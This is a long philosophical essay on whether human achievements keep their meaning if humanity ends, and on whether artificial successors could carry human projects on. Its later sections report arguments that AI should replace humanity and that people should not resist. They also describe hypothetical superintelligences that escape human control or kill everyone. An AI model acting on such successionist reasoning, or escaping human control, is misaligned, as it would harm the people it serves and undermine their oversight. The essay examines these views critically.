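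Scheffler considers whether the last people would still play games. A Monopoly player who wants to put a hotel on her square has no reason to stop wanting it because humanity is about to end, since the hotel never mattered outside the game. But people may enjoy games because they are a break from things that really matter, and if little else mattered, there would be less to take a break from. Or the last people might play more, as a substitute for what they had lost, just as people in James's novel lavish affection on dolls and pets. A generation with only such substitutes to live for would be badly off, so Callard is right to want more for them.

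Johnston suggests that the last people could look back with gratitude on everything good that had filled human lives, as some people do when they are dying. He admits that horror at what was coming would mute their gratitude, but he does not think that would make it mistaken. His suggestion has an advantage over Wolf's, because even the last survivor could be grateful.

Callard gives the humanities the task of preparing for this. She thinks scientists and politicians should delay the last generation for as long as possible, while humanists learn to explain why human experience is worth having even though we will lose all of it. If the model is roughly right, the humanists' work would also benefit people long before the end, because anything that raises *a* for the last generation raises it for everyone who shares their understanding of what makes life worthwhile.

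### Whether it matters when the end comes

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter which generation is the last. The last people will suffer a special misfortune, because nobody will carry on what they care about, but postponing the end only passes that misfortune to a later generation. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman writes that "it makes no very obvious difference" which generation suffers it, since one of them must.

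His view of this misfortune holds in the numerical model. Every finite history with the same *a* and *b* ends with generations at 78.4, 64 and 40, whether it lasts a thousand years or a million. A longer history has more generations near 100 before the decline begins. Anyone who thinks it is good for more good lives to exist therefore has an impersonal reason to prefer a longer one, but that reason has nothing to do with sparing people from being last.

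Lenman still thinks we have reasons to want the end to come later. He calls them generation-centred reasons, meaning reasons that a particular generation has because of its own attachments. As Handfield reports, Lenman compares our dismay at an early end to that of a couple who have always planned to have children and then discover they can't. Their disappointment is reasonable even if the world is no worse for having one family fewer. Similarly, we have started things that we hoped other people would continue. These reasons can be outweighed, and Lenman thinks it would be wrong to create many people we knew would suffer just so that we could have successors.

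Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that only a generation-centred view can explain why extinction is bad. The last people may watch their projects fail, grieve repeatedly as others die, and think constantly about their own deaths. Someone who cared equally about everyone's experiences would be distressed for them, whichever generation she belonged to. This explains well why we feel for the last people, but it does not answer Lenman's point about timing, because the last people will have these experiences whenever they live.

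Not everyone shares the generation-centred concern. Trisel, who finds Lenman's impersonal argument convincing, quotes the economist Lester Thurow's reply to a speaker who had compared the earth's 4.5 billion years to one flight around the world. Thurow said he did not care whether humanity stayed on the plane for another eight feet or another three times around the earth. Eight feet on that scale is less than 300 years. Thurow may have meant it, but many of the projects that other people care about would take longer than that.

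Handfield points out that generation-centred reasons always favour delay. Postponing the end benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, and it does not make the new last generation worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. So every generation that faces the end will have a strong reason to put it off. Handfield thinks this could eventually lead to a tragic conflict. If conditions became so bad that any further lives would be wretched, it would be better overall for humanity to end, but the people alive would still badly want successors.

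For people who live long before the end, the same reasons become much weaker. Someone who has spent her life compiling a dictionary has good reason to hope that humanity will last another century, and perhaps another thousand years. It is hard to see what she would gain if it lasted two million years rather than one million. Handfield makes a similar comparison with the past, arguing that if people gave up philosophy shortly after Handfield's death, this would threaten Handfield's projects far more than Plato's.

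## Whether a finished achievement can lose its meaning later

People have read Plato for more than two thousand years, and nothing can change that now. This is one reason the end of philosophy would threaten his projects less than Handfield's. A stronger claim is that once someone has finished a piece of work, nothing that happens later can make it less meaningful. Whether this is right depends on what an achievement is and when it counts as finished.

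### What an achievement consists of

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory she developed in her book *Achievement* (2015). On her account, every achievement has a process that ends in a product. An acorn's growth into an oak also fits this description, so she adds two conditions. The process must be difficult, so climbing Everest is an achievement but reaching the top by helicopter is not. The person must also be competent, because someone who succeeded with no idea what she was doing would not deserve the credit. Luck can still play a large part, as it did in the development of penicillin. In the words of a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an achievement requires that "the process competently causes the product".

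Bradford argues that crossing a finish line and standing on a mountain have no value in themselves, yet a record marathon and the first ascent of Everest are great achievements. She thinks achievements are good because they exercise the will and reason, two capacities characteristic of human beings. A valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, makes an achievement even better.

Thomas Hurka's definition is similar. *Event Summary* (Moore, 2024), a report on lectures Hurka gave at Oxford, describes an achievement as the competent and successful realisation of an intention, where the competence explains the success. Hurka and Bradford disagree about what makes one achievement greater than another. Bradford judges by how much effort the person needed. Hurka (2024) objects that a virtuoso violinist who effortlessly plays a piece that few others could manage has surely achieved something. He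 judges by the goal instead. An achievement is greater if its goal covers more people, places and times, and also if the person has to reach many other goals on the way to it.

Bradford's definition doesn't depend on anything that happens after the product exists. By then it is settled whether the process was difficult and whether the person competently caused the product. The same is true of Hurka's definition, but success can come long after the work. Hurka takes an example from Derek Parfit, of someone who works to preserve Venice and dies before anyone knows whether the city will survive. If it does survive, and her efforts helped, her work was successful and counts as an achievement. She achieved much less by the same work if Venice sinks the year after her death.

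A person can therefore finish her part before anyone has reached the goal. The mathematician with her checked proof has finished her part and reached the goal, but the Venice campaigner has only finished her part, so whether she achieved anything still depends on the future.

Hurka also thinks goals that connect us with people before and after us, such as keeping a tradition going, have special value, so he finds some truth in Scheffler's view. But he thinks it is a great exaggeration to conclude that we would see no point in living if humanity had thirty years left. He says he would go on playing golf and doing philosophy.

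### The fixity of the past

The idea that finished work is safe rests on an argument about time:

1. Nothing that happens later can make it true that a past event did not happen.
2. A finished achievement is a past event.
3. The value of a past event depends only on what had happened by the time it was over.
4. Therefore nothing that happens later can reduce the value of a finished achievement.

The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Man's Search for Meaning*, his account of surviving the Nazi concentration camps. He arrived at Auschwitz with the manuscript of his first book hidden in his coat, and he lost it. In a passage in Sloww's *Man's Search for Meaning*, he recalls thinking that neither a child nor a book of his would survive him, and wondering whether his life therefore had no meaning.

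Frankl also tried to comfort his fellow prisoners by reminding them of the past, as davidcharles.info's *Victor Frankl Man's Search for Meaning* (2018) describes. Everything they had done, thought and suffered was over, but they had brought it into being. "Having been is also a kind of being," he told them, "and perhaps the surest kind." According to Daily Philosophy's *Happy in a Concentration Camp?*, he reasoned that people can lose a possibility only until they act on it. Once they have acted, it is safe in the past, where "nothing is irretrievably lost but everything irrevocably stored." In a passage on AZ Quotes, he adds that people usually see only the stubble field of what has gone and overlook the "full granaries" where they have stored their deeds and joys.

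The first premise is hard to deny. It requires only that it will always be true that the prisoners did what they did, not Frankl's more ambitious idea that past things still have a kind of being. Russell took similar comfort from the past.

But the permanence of the past only preserves whatever value an event had. A guard's cruelty is as permanent as a prisoner's kindness, and tying a shoelace is as permanent as proving a theorem. Someone who doubts that her work was ever worth doing will not be reassured to hear that she will always have done it. And someone who thinks the work's value depended on later readers can accept the first two premises and reject the third.

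There are good reasons to doubt the third premise. Nobody could undo the shot that Gavrilo Princip fired in Sarajevo in June 1914, but it led to a world war only because of what governments did over the next few weeks. Without changing the shot, those governments made something true of it that would otherwise have been false. David Velleman (1991) points out in *Well-Being and Time* that we can similarly make a liar of someone after he has spoken without causing anything to happen in the past. If later events can make a shot the start of a war, perhaps they can also make a piece of work more or less worthwhile.

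### Later success and earlier effort

Velleman asks us to compare two lives with equal amounts of well-being. One goes from a deprived childhood through years of struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other has the good years first and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the improving life better, but he denies that this is because good things count for more when they come late. A politician who wins office after years of failure has shown that his struggles were worthwhile. If he had won the lottery instead and retired, he might have been just as happy, but his struggles would have been unnecessary.

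Another of Velleman's examples compares two lives that each include ten years of unhappy marriage. In the first, you divorce and find happiness with someone else. In the second, you become happy with your first spouse and come to see the bad years as the foundation of that happiness. Velleman supposes that the two lives are equally good or bad day by day. He still prefers the second, because its later happiness redeems the bad years, whereas in the first life it only offsets them. He thinks a story of "efforts rewarded" is better than one of efforts wasted.

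A finished achievement can lose its meaning later only if one event can affect the meaning of another. *Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010) defines a later event as having this effect when it limits how we can truthfully evaluate the earlier one and which feelings about it are appropriate. The connection between the events also matters. *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance* (2024) argues that a good event redeems an earlier bad one only if a mediating factor links them, so a lottery win that merely follows a struggle does not redeem it.

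Velleman thinks later events can change what a period contributes to someone's life as a whole, but not how well off the person was at the time. So he and Frankl can both be right. If a prisoner shared his bread one day, nothing can alter the good he did that day, but what the day contributed to his whole life could still depend on what came next.

In *Meaningfulness and Time*, Kauppinen extends the idea beyond a single lifetime. He holds that a life is ideally meaningful when "challenging efforts lead to lasting successes". A success lasts within a person's life if her later activities build on it, and beyond her life if it affects other people, perhaps including future generations. He thinks Martin Luther King's efforts in the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 would have been less meaningful if the boycott had failed.

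This gives some support to the survival claim, because no success can last beyond a person's life if nobody is left to benefit from it. But Kauppinen is describing an ideal, and he thinks lives that fall well short of it can still have a good deal of meaning. He imagines Joan, a doctor who raises the money for a clinic for the poor in Africa and runs it successfully until soldiers murder the staff and patients and destroy the building. She ends up dejected, working a repetitive night job. He compares her with James, a janitor who finds ten million dollars of drug money and spends a decade enjoying it. Kauppinen stipulates that Joan is no happier overall than James, and that her life gets worse while his gets better, yet he judges her life to be more meaningful. Although the attack took a great deal from her, it did not make her treatment of the patients pointless.

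Some writers doubt that we should judge lives as stories. According to Nautilus' *Don't Treat Your Life as a Project*, anyone who sees her life as an arc heading for a climax must also see it as a potential failure, and nobody has to see it that way. Cahn and Vitrano, in *The Trajectory of a Life*, question the preference for lives that improve. They compare a scholar whose career begins brilliantly and then disappoints with one who struggles for years and ends as an international star, and ask whether it is really so hard not to prefer the second career.

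In their example, people at the end of the first scholar's career still admire the early achievement, although what followed disappoints them. The later failures change our view of the career but not of the achievement. This fits Velleman's cases too. The politician's struggles and the couple's unhappy years were efforts towards something that had not happened yet, so later events could still determine whether they were rewarded or wasted. The third premise of the argument from the past is therefore plausible when someone has fully reached her goal, but false when the goal is still ahead of her.

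### Undoing an achievement and cutting it short

Some goals are harder to classify because achieving them means making a lasting change. The Montgomery boycotters wanted to end segregation on the buses, and they succeeded. If the city had brought it back a year later, it would still be true that they had won in 1956, but they would have won only a year's relief, and their victory would have amounted to less.

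If humanity had died out in 1957, the Montgomery bus boycott would have benefited far fewer people than it did. But extinction would not have reversed its achievement, because nobody would have had to sit on a segregated bus again. In general, the end of humanity stops a finished achievement from doing further good, but it does not bring back the evil that the achievement removed or make a theorem false.

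A defender of the survival claim can reply that missing out on further meaning is bad enough. If humanity had died out with van Gogh in 1890, he would never have had the posthumous fame that seems to have added meaning to his life. This is right, so the independence claim needs careful wording. If an achievement's "full" meaning is the most it could ever have had, few achievements have it whatever happens afterwards, since later generations could nearly always have added something. Defenders of the independence claim need only a more modest sense, in which an achievement has its full meaning if it has everything that made it worth doing. Van Gogh's paintings could meet that standard in 1890, unless he painted them only for posterity.

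### Work that humanity has not finished

Perhaps the most important human work belongs to unfinished projects. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it was exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were not yet complete. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to work out what this could mean.

Knutzen thinks humanity has work left to do if it has taken on projects with a goal that it can approach, and perhaps reach, and if reaching that goal would be valuable. Having started a project is not enough, since a climber has no reason to finish a climb merely because she is halfway up. His main example is science, whose goal is a systematic understanding of nature. He thinks art is different because it has no goal against which to measure progress. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly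 said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

Knutzen calls the value of continuing something perpetuation-value, and the value of advancing or completing it progress-value. He argues that Scheffler's account mostly concerns perpetuation-value. If people only want later generations to preserve what they value, each generation might as well pass on the same culture unchanged.

A more common view is that extinction would be bad because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Knutzen is inclined to accept this as part of the explanation, but he thinks unfinished work is a separate loss. If only total welfare matters, it makes no difference in itself whether the good lives come in one generation or a trillion, and more welfare would always be better. A project is different because its later stages build on its earlier ones and it can be completed.

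To separate the two losses, he imagines that future scientists find a unified theory of all physical forces that makes nobody better off. He thinks the discovery would still be meaningful. He also compares a long future in which culture hardly develops with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. If people are equally well off on average, the long future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

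Knutzen considers the objection that scientific progress may seem pointless if it makes nobody better off. By analogy, we would have no reason to arrange people holding lights into a pattern that would look beautiful from space if nobody would ever see it and the people holding the lights would get nothing out of it. Knutzen replies that scientists, unlike the people with the lights, are pursuing something worth having, and can find meaning in their part in it. Anyone who insists that only welfare could give science a point is assuming what the two sides disagree about.

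If humanity ever completed all such work, this reason for regretting extinction would disappear. It would never have existed if our ancestors had not started any such work. Knutzen accepts both consequences because he thinks extinction would be bad for other reasons. People who had completed science could still have friendships, make art and think about the physics they had inherited.

Knutzen compares such work to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners share in the victory, though they died long before. Extinction would be like abandoning the race. Physics would never be completed, so Isaac Newton would have no share in its completion. He would still have explained the fall of an apple and the orbits of the planets with a single law, which was an achievement in its own right. But Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's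 own contribution when so many other people are involved.

Knutzen also mentions philosophers who argue that we owe it to past people to keep humanity going, because this would make their sacrifices worthwhile. He is sceptical of this argument and does not rely on it. At most it could apply to sacrifices that still need something from us. The sacrifice of a nurse who died of the plague after saving ten of her patients was already worthwhile.

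### Three cases

If humanity ended next year, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's first ascent of Everest in 1953 would lose nothing that made it an achievement. As Bradford says, being on top of a mountain was never valuable in itself, so the ascent has no valuable product that extinction could cut short. Hurka observes that a very localised goal, such as standing on a particular mountain on a particular day, can require a person to reach many other goals first. The two climbers had reached all of theirs by the time they stood on the summit, and whether they were the first depends only on who had been there before them.

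The independence claim is strongest for the first ascent of Everest, though slightly weaker if part of the point was to open the way for other climbers. Thousands have followed Hillary and Tenzing since, and if that added any meaning to the first ascent, the end of humanity would not remove it.

The eradication of smallpox is less simple. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The doctors wanted people to live without smallpox, and people have done so for more than forty-five years. They didn't just want nobody to catch it again, since human extinction would guarantee that too. The independence claim is right that nothing that happens later can undo those years. Someone who would have died of smallpox as a child in 1985, but instead grew up and had children, has had that life whatever happens next year.

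The strain arises because eradication is done mainly for the future. Finding the last few cases in remote villages takes enormous effort and helps few of the people alive at the time. It is worth doing mainly because nobody afterwards will have to fear the disease or vaccinate against it. If humanity had ended in 1981, the doctors would have shown just as much skill, but the final years of the search would have been hard to justify. The benefits have surely outweighed the effort by now, but if humanity ended today, they would still fall far short of what the doctors had hoped for. Even so, extinction would be less of a defeat for them than an escape of the virus from a laboratory, because after an escape we could no longer say that they had rid humanity of smallpox for good.

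Finally, suppose that humanity ends while physicists are still searching for a unified theory of all physical forces. Nobody has achieved the theory, so the independence claim doesn't apply to the theory itself. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Giving Your Life Meaning*, a life devoted to an aim has a purpose whether or not the person achieves it, but has meaning only if she does. By that standard, the life of a physicist who lived only for the theory would have had a purpose but no meaning.

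This seems too harsh, because she would have achieved other things along the way. Hurka illustrates this with a deliberately simple scoring system, in which each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose the physicist solves four small problems to solve two larger ones, and solves those to find the theory. The small problems are worth 4 units in total, the larger ones 6 and the theory 7, which makes 17. If she pursues the theory competently but never finds it, Hurka would halve its 7 units to 3.5 and leave the value of the solved problems unchanged, so the total falls to 13.5. Kauppinen adds that doing one's best is sometimes worthwhile in itself, and that activities such as contemplation have their goal present at every moment.

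The independence claim is hardest to defend for the physicists who solved nothing. One of them may have spent thirty years on an approach that did not work. If physics continues, a colleague may learn from her failure and find a better approach, which would redeem those years in something like Velleman's sense. If humanity ends next year, her work will lose its only chance of contributing to an achievement, whereas a finished achievement would only be prevented from gaining extra meaning.

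## Whether artificial minds could carry human projects on

A colleague who learned from the unsuccessful physicist's thirty years of work could redeem it, and that colleague might not have to be human. In Scheffler's scenarios, nobody is left to continue what people had begun. But a successor, meaning a non-human or post-human mind, might instead take humanity's place and carry its projects on. Whether this would satisfy the survival claim depends on what has to survive.

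### What counts as humanity continuing

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns doubts that most people believe humanity lasts as long as any member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. She offers three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can stay alive and have children but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so people live on without complex language, art or science. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. The species survives in all three cases, but she suspects that many of us would say humanity was over.

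She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. A mathematician who lived just before this began would have many human successors, but none would ever hear of her proof.

These cases suggest that humanity consists in what people can do, such as reason, make art and flourish. If so, it could continue without any people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on threats to humanity's existence, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord, who works on the same subject, uses the word to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. If people uploaded their minds to computers, or built conscious machines that made discoveries and enjoyed their lives, humanity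 in this sense would continue after the last human being died.

Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making another one, but a forest survives only if new trees replace those that die. The comparison also applies to the dispute over whether machines could carry on human projects. If beeches gradually replace all the oaks in a wood, the wood is still there, but someone who loved it for its oaks has lost what she loved.

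Finneron-Burns argues that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so her three cases all count as extinction, and so does replacement by machines. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Which species reasons and creates may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind.

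Her definition fits how most people talk about extinction, but her conclusion is harder to accept. Although kinship explains why we would grieve for our species, it does not show that a mathematician would be wrong to prefer a future where someone reads her proof over one where nobody does.

The survival claim is about activities, which need different kinds of survivors. A cure for human cancers needs human bodies to treat, a rabbi's teaching needs people who keep studying the Talmud, and a proof needs minds that can follow it. We can't work out which of these a machine could provide by defining "humanity."

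### Survivors who would not know us

Altshuler thinks it matters to us that anyone lives on after our deaths in large part because it offers us a kind of personal survival. We want to leave traces that express who we were, and he explains why they might help by using Derek Parfit's view that survival comes in degrees. Parfit thought his death would break the direct links between his present experiences and future ones, but other people would still remember him and act on his advice.

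On this account, a trace helps us survive only if it leads to further experiences in someone who recognises it. Many philosophers deny that this is really survival. Altshuler replies that the wish for it could still explain our concern for the future, even if it is irrational.

In the infertility scenario, other animals would outlive us. They would not remember us or respond to anything individual in our lives, so they could not give us even partial survival. Altshuler still calls them "the next best thing to an afterlife", and concludes that we should care more about the species that humanity threatens to destroy.

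He is writing about animals such as rhinos, but his reasoning also applies to machines. A machine that studied the mathematician's proof and built on it would respond to her particular way of thinking, which no rhino could do. But unlike a rhino, the machine might have no experiences, and then her work would not lead to any further experiences either.

### A proposal for artificial heirs

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose that we prepare artificial heirs in case we cannot prevent our extinction. They believe that humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and they want us to survive. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made that impossible, humanoid robots might preserve part of our value and pass it on.

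The model for a robot heir is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), in which a mother fears that her sick daughter will die and wants the girl's robot companion to learn to impersonate her. A robot heir would observe a particular person and copy her voice, knowledge, affections and tastes. It would receive her memories as stories, images and sounds. Other robots would combine typical human traits without copying any one person.

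The plan would work only if the disaster came slowly. Nobody could build billions of such robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, exclude criminals, or choose writers and artists for their rich inner lives. They also doubt that a society of only kind, submissive Klaras would be best. Because they don't expect the world to agree, they would let a machine-learning algorithm select the traits that best suit our successors and reflect our better side. They admit that such algorithms can be biased. A more basic problem is that the algorithm's designers would have to decide what our better side is, which is what people disagree about.

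Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious, at least not as we are, and so would preserve only part of what is valuable in human life. But they think the robots could still behave morally, for example by accepting damage to help another, and could advance knowledge, probably more efficiently than people do. The robots might even bring back conscious life, by starting again from chemicals or by speeding up the evolution of simple organisms.

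The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises the worry that this effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. It grants that some insurance is sensible, since prevention may fail. But the insurance would be of little use if the danger came from a superintelligent AI that had escaped human control. If the robots could stop that AI from interfering with the plan, they could presumably also stop it from killing us.

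The main doubt in the commentary is about consciousness. If a person is a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, and we can define these by their functions alone, then a person might survive as an unconscious machine. But the commentary suggests that few of us would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we could use them to finish a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. It also describes a world in which unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing games, science, morality and culture, and no conscious being notices. According to the commentary, such a world probably wouldn't have much value, and the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

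The sleepwalking example is most persuasive about novels, because a novel is largely for the experience of reading it. The case of mathematics is less clear, because an unconscious machine's proof would be just as valid as a human one, and the machine could use it to prove further theorems. It is much more doubtful that the machine would know those theorems in the sense in which knowledge is good for its own sake.

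### Continuing a project and storing its record

A successor could continue human mathematics only if it did mathematics itself and had learned the subject from us. An archive buried on the moon could preserve every known theorem for a billion years without doing any mathematics. A distant civilisation that proved all our theorems without ever having heard of us would be doing mathematics but not continuing ours.

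An artificial mind that carried on a human project would need to understand it. A machine can copy a proof correctly without understanding it, but it needs understanding to find a gap in the proof or to see that the method would solve a different problem. Understanding also includes some sense of which questions are worth asking. A machine that generated true statements of arithmetic forever, with no preference for interesting ones, would contribute little to mathematics.

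An artificial mind would also need to care about the project it carried on. It is hard to see how an unconscious machine could have the emotions that Scheffler counts as part of valuing something, though it might seem to care if it worked on open problems and corrected errors without being told to.

A successor could care about human projects without keeping all of them, since values change, as Shiffrin pointed out. It might still be continuing what we began if it considered our mathematics and came to prefer some better form of enquiry, but it would not be if it deleted our mathematics to free up storage.

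Whether the successor must also be conscious depends partly on the project. A machine could finish a catalogue of the stars without feeling anything, but the catalogue might then interest no one. In that case, Johnston could fairly ask how finishing it would help us.

In the numerical model, *a* is the meaning a generation has of its own. If only conscious beings can have such meaning, *a* is zero for every generation of unconscious machines, so they have nothing to pass back, however long their line lasts. The last human generation then has only its own *a*, as if nothing had come after it. If the machines eventually brought back conscious life, some meaning could reach us through them, but each unconscious generation in between would reduce it.

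### The view that AI is humanity's rightful heir

Lavazza and Vilaça think of artificial successors as a last resort, but others welcome them. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described a future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He compared the machines of his time to newborns that needed their parents' care, and expected machines to become as complex as we are within a century and later to surpass everything we know. A Social Science Research Council summary of the book gives a shorter forecast, that machines would match human abilities within forty years.

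Parents usually hope that their children will outlive and outdo them, so calling the machines our children makes their success sound like ours, but parents don't usually expect their children to get rid of them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them, accepts that AI might do this. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thinks that AI will inevitably succeed us and may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist.

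Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included people from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

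Faggella told the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of experience we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The astronomer Martin Rees takes a similar view on Faggella's podcast. According to The Trajectory's *If they're conscious, we should step aside*, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be missing a chance to seed a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species.

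Some guests at the symposium hoped to merge with machines or upload their own minds. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) stresses the difference between people who want to build new minds that simply displace us and people who want to become posthuman themselves and then let the biological species disappear. The difference matters for human projects because an uploaded mathematician would presumably bring her memories and unfinished problems with her, while a mind built from nothing might have no interest in either.

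A researcher at an AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. A machine that learns from our writing does inherit something from us, but it might not care about what it inherited.

### The argument for stepping aside

The best argument for replacement starts from the idea, which Finneron-Burns discusses, that we value humanity for its capacities:

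1. Human beings matter because of what they can experience, understand and do, and not because of their biology.
2. Artificial minds could have these capacities to a much greater degree.
3. If two kinds of being compete for the same resources, the resources should go to the kind whose lives would be more valuable.
4. Therefore, if such minds would compete with us, we should let them replace us.

In 2017, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if artificial minds would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that our resources could go to them. His argument is about which lives are better, and it does not depend on the idea that creating AI is humanity's purpose.

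Samuel denies that anyone can judge us from a cosmic vantage point. She writes that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". That view gives us a reason to protect ourselves, much as Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship does. But if artificial minds were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too, so Samuel's point does not show that their lives would be worth less than ours.

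The second premise is only about what is possible, and the minds people actually build may be very different. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they care about all minds, including artificial ones, and hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it. But they think a superintelligence built with today's understanding might well not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that kills everyone and then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches and the AI itself cannot enjoy.

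Faggella can answer that such an AI would not be a worthy successor. This is a good answer, but his argument then works only if someone can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one before handing over the world. Anyone who says we should not resist succession, whatever the successor is like, cannot give this answer.

The third premise assumes that people and artificial minds would have to compete. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that they could coexist. Torres thinks this is implausible, because people would be useless to superior posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. If Torres is right, we have a strong reason not to create such minds. It would be odd to make way for them because we predict that they would push us aside.

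### Harm to people who did not agree

Even if our successors would have better lives than ours, replacing us could wrong the people alive at the time. Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people against their will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so it would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because it rules out future happiness, art or scientific progress. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

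A successor could reduce the further losses, for example by completing physics or having happy lives of its own, but killing eight billion people would be just as bad. The argument for stepping aside is mostly about how good the world would be afterwards, so it does not address this objection. Yudkowsky and Soares say that killing everyone who stands in the way of your vision of the future is how a supervillain behaves.

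Someone who thinks that only the total amount of value matters can reply that enough happy artificial lives would outweigh even this harm. But the same reasoning would permit killing any group of people to make room for happier people or machines. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the third premise.

The objection would not apply if everyone agreed to have no more children, live out their lives in comfort and leave the world to their artificial successors. But each person would have to agree for herself, and being talked into it by a much cleverer machine might not count as free agreement.

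There is little sign that people would agree. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) discusses a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures people in Silicon Valley hope AI will bring. Teslo reports that Americans do not find these supposed utopias desirable. People who don't want to live in such a future seem unlikely to give up their lives for one. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accuses Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page, who has also defended letting digital minds take over, of "playing dice with humanity's future". He thinks it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower us and are designed to have their own self-interest.

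### Two successors and one proof

Suppose that humanity dies out peacefully and by choice, so that nobody is wronged, and that conscious artificial minds take over. They inherit the mathematician's proof, among other things.

In one version of this future, the new minds learned mathematics from human books and find it absorbing. One of them simplifies a step in the mathematician's proof, uses the method to solve a problem she had left open, and teaches it to others. No human readers remain, nor any great-grandchildren who might have been proud of her, but her work again has students and leads to new theorems. Human mathematics continues even though humanity is extinct by Finneron-Burns's definition. If the proof needed a future to have its full meaning, this one seems to be enough.

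In the other version, the new minds are just as conscious and even happier, but have no interest in anything people did. They keep the human library because it takes up little space, but they never open it. The universe may contain more good than ever before, and these minds could well count as worthy successors by Faggella's standard. But the mathematician's project fares no better than if no one had come after her. Anyone who hopes AI will carry on human projects therefore needs it to care about human work, and making it conscious and happy would not guarantee that.

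Even minds that loved mathematics might have little use for her proof. If they could prove the theorem themselves in a second, they might never look at how she did it. In Knutzen's relay race, later runners start where earlier ones stopped. The new minds would have inherited mathematics from people like her, but they would not need the result that took her twelve years.

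## The argument that creating superintelligence is the point of human life

Superintelligent minds might owe their existence to people like the mathematician, even if they had no use for her proof. In *The Silicon Man*, an essay published in Arena magazine in March 2026, Ginevra Davis argues that this could be enough to give human history a point.

Davis imagines aliens visiting our part of the galaxy ten thousand years from now. They find no people, only a superintelligent AI, or a swarm of them, building Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy) or doing something we would find even stranger. She asks whether human life was meaningful, and whether its meaning was to build superintelligence.

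The aliens could not tell from the Dyson spheres whether people's lives had been meaningful. They would have to find out how people had lived, whom they had loved and what they had discovered. Davis accepts that individuals find meaning in many things, but she thinks the human species as a whole may have a single cosmic purpose: "man evolved to mine the silicon."

### Musk's bootloader posts

Davis takes the word "bootloader" from Elon Musk. A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do, though it may stay on the machine. On 3 August 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped we were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025, he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be true, and did not repeat the hope.

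Davis traces Musk's worry to a conversation in 2012 with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that colonies on Mars would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. Davis reads the 2025 post as Musk giving up after a decade of looking for an answer, though she also finds some awe in it.

Musk was more cheerful in his October 2026 post, where he counted spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success. Torres reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus found the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be saying that we are building a successor species.

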